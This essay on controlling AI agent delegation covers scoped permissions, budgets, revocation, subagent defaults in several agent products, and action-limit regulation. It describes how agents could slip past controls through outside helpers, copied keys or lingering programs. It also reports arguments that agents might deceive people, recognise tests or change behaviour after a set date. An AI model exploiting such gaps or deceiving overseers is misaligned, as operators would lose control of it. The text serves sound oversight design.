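*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent delegating a task should issue a new permission that covers only what the task requires, and never hand on its full authority. A laundry robot that may open the wardrobe, run the washing machine and order detergent might allow its helper only to open the wardrobe. The helper can pass on no more than that. However long the chain of helpers grows, these permissions prevent any of them from doing something through the system that the first robot was not allowed to do.

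Taken literally, the rule also limits the length of a delegation chain. If a robot has three permissions and each handover has to drop at least one, there can be only three handovers, and the last delegate can't do anything. This resembles the case of the agents that trusted successors with ever weaker theories. But permissions can be divided very finely, so that permission to read a table with a million rows could shrink a million times before nothing was left.

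Narrowing delegates' permissions also doesn't limit how often they use them. If the robot gives 100 helpers permission to order detergent, the household may receive 100 deliveries. Designers therefore need to combine permissions with a budget that all the delegates share.

For high-stakes tasks, Tomašev and colleagues propose granting access only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. To enforce a deadline on a whole chain of delegates, the system must also make each delegate's permission expire no later than that of the agent that created it.

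Sometimes operators need to withdraw a permission early. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a system detects suspicious behaviour, it should cancel the active permissions along the whole delegation chain, which requires a record of who received permission from whom. How quickly a delegate loses access depends on how the system checks permissions. If it consults a central register every time, the delegate loses access at its next attempt. If it accepts any permission issued in the last ten minutes, the delegate may have up to ten minutes left. Cancelling the permission also doesn't help if the delegate has already copied a key that gives access without it.

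The first agent may not be able to watch the whole chain, because it deals with its own delegate, which may withhold the names of the agents it uses in turn. In the DeepMind framework, each agent monitors its own delegates and sends signed reports up the chain. A signature shows who wrote a report but not whether it is true, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside party certify each agent's monitoring.

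*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, adds that every chain of authority should lead back to a human. Each chain should have a record, in a form people can understand, of what each agent was authorised to do and under what conditions. People should also decide in advance what agents may delegate. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to propose a change but need an independent review before adding it to security-sensitive code.

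### What agent software does by default

OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex, its coding agent, on 16 March 2026, according to Willison's *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*. In May, OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation listed default limits of six open agent threads and a depth of 1, which lets the first agent start delegates but doesn't let those delegates start their own. Operators can change both limits.

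Codex originally started subagents only when a user asked for them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets*, describes a later mode in which Codex can start them without being asked. The caps on threads and depth still apply, and every subagent inherits the sandbox rules of the session that started it.

OpenClaw, another agent program, applies its caps separately to each agent, so a delegate that may start others gets its own allowance instead of sharing the first agent's. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed a default cap of five active delegates per agent. If an operator permitted three levels of delegates, this cap would allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 active agents.

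Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the October 2026 documentation for its Hermes agent, gives a default limit of ten parallel subagents, which operators can raise with no fixed maximum. When a subagent finishes, Hermes ends any background programs that the subagent started. Before finishing, the subagent can hand up to three of these programs to its parent, which can then stop them like its own. A user's stop command ends the subagents running in the background and any delegates they are waiting for. If Hermes crashes while a subagent is working, it records the subagent's outcome as unknown because it can't tell whether the subagent's external actions took effect.

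Delegates often inherit all of their parent's permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the built-in subagents follow the parent conversation's permission rules, though most have fewer tools. In Nous Research's Hermes, a delegate can gain access that its parent lacks, because operators can let subagents run under another user profile with that profile's passwords and keys. Nous Research warns operators to list only profiles they are willing to share.

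Defaults can also change before the documentation does. According to the blog claudefa.st, Claude Code began letting subagents start their own subagents in version 2.1.172, while the official documentation still said that they couldn't. An operator who relied on the documentation would have expected one level of delegates but could have got several levels.

### Delegates outside the accounts

These controls cover only delegates that agents start through the system. If the laundry robot spends $5 of its shared budget on hiring a neighbour for the evening, the accounts record the $5 but not the work done by the neighbour, or by a friend the neighbour calls in to help. They don't record free help, whether it comes from a person or an online service. The robot might also leave a program on a remote computer that starts the washing machine every night. Cancelling the robot's permissions would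 stop that program only if the program still needed them.

A system can make it harder for agents to escape their limits through delegation by blocking all contact with the outside world except through channels it controls. Hiring someone, sending a message or installing a program would then require permission. The system would only have to check what leaves it, which is simpler than determining what counts as a subagent. But this would also slow useful work, since even ordering detergent would have to pass a check.

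Operators can also make whatever an agent leaves behind temporary. They could run the agent on a computer that they erase afterwards, and give each new account and scheduled program a named owner and an expiry date. Outside services could refuse requests that don't show which person authorised them and how much budget remains, but this would help only with services that take part.

Similarly, if an agent asks Wang's gate for lasting access to something, the risk estimate must cover every use of that access and all its later effects. A program that will run for ten years should therefore use much more of the risk budget than one that stops tonight. But the estimate requires predicting what the program will do in those ten years, which is hard if the program is at all complex. Predicting what a person hired by the agent will do is even harder.

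### Proposals for law

Legislators could require such limits instead of leaving them to operators. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen and co-authors go further, arguing that regulators should not permit the development of long-term planning agents trained with enough resources to have dangerous abilities. These agents could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, reports their argument that such agents could deceive people and escape human control. They add that realistic tests would be dangerous, and that an agent might behave well only because it recognised a test.

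Osogami objects that they don't say how much is enough, and that the only specific measure they offer is the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses the same measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on developers of such models. A 2023 US executive order also relied on training computation before President Trump repealed it. But an agent can gain much of its ability by reasoning for longer after training. Limiting the computation used for this reasoning is difficult too, because an agent can store its conclusions and reuse them later.

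A ban based only on how far ahead each program plans would also miss a long project run by a series of agents with short planning horizons. Regulators would have to examine the whole system, including the notes that one agent leaves for the next.

Osogami proposes to limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers would tell a regulator which actions their agent can take, how many it may take by itself, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very low risk, the regulator could allow 100. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit, and developers who broke the rules would face penalties.

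Osogami would count all the actions of several agents working together as one tree, which works like a shared budget. If an agent with a limit of 1,000 actions started ten delegates with 1,000 each, they could take 11,000 actions in total. All eleven agents would share the original 1,000 if their actions were counted as one tree.

The number of actions is an imperfect measure of danger, since one bank transfer can do more damage than a thousand searches. Osogami accepts that longer sequences aren't always more dangerous, but argues that they let an agent achieve more, whether good or bad. As with the steps in a planning horizon, the limit also depends on what counts as one action. If the laundry robot's one permitted action is to send a request to an outside agent, that agent may take a thousand actions in response. Osogami lets developers propose the definition, which gives them a reason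 to define an action broadly so that they use up less of their limit. A regulator would have to insist on a definition that includes what others do at the agent's request.

Shorter sequences also provide limited evidence, because developers can test only a tiny sample of them. An agent with only ten possible actions has ten billion sequences of ten actions. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a certain date and then change. A record of safe short sequences before that date wouldn't reveal this, but the limit would still restrict what the agent could do before it had to stop.

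People are as much at risk of approving out of habit here as when they decide whether to restart an agent. With a limit of 100 actions, a job that takes 10,000 needs about 100 approvals. Osogami says people should supervise any further actions carefully, but the more useful the agent is, the more work careful supervision takes.

Counting actions as a tree also requires the agents to know that they are working together. Osogami proposes that agents without a central controller tell one another what they have done, to keep a common count. If agents cooperate by chance, for example because one builds on a file that another left behind, nobody knows that their actions belong in the same tree. Osogami says he has no solution for this case.
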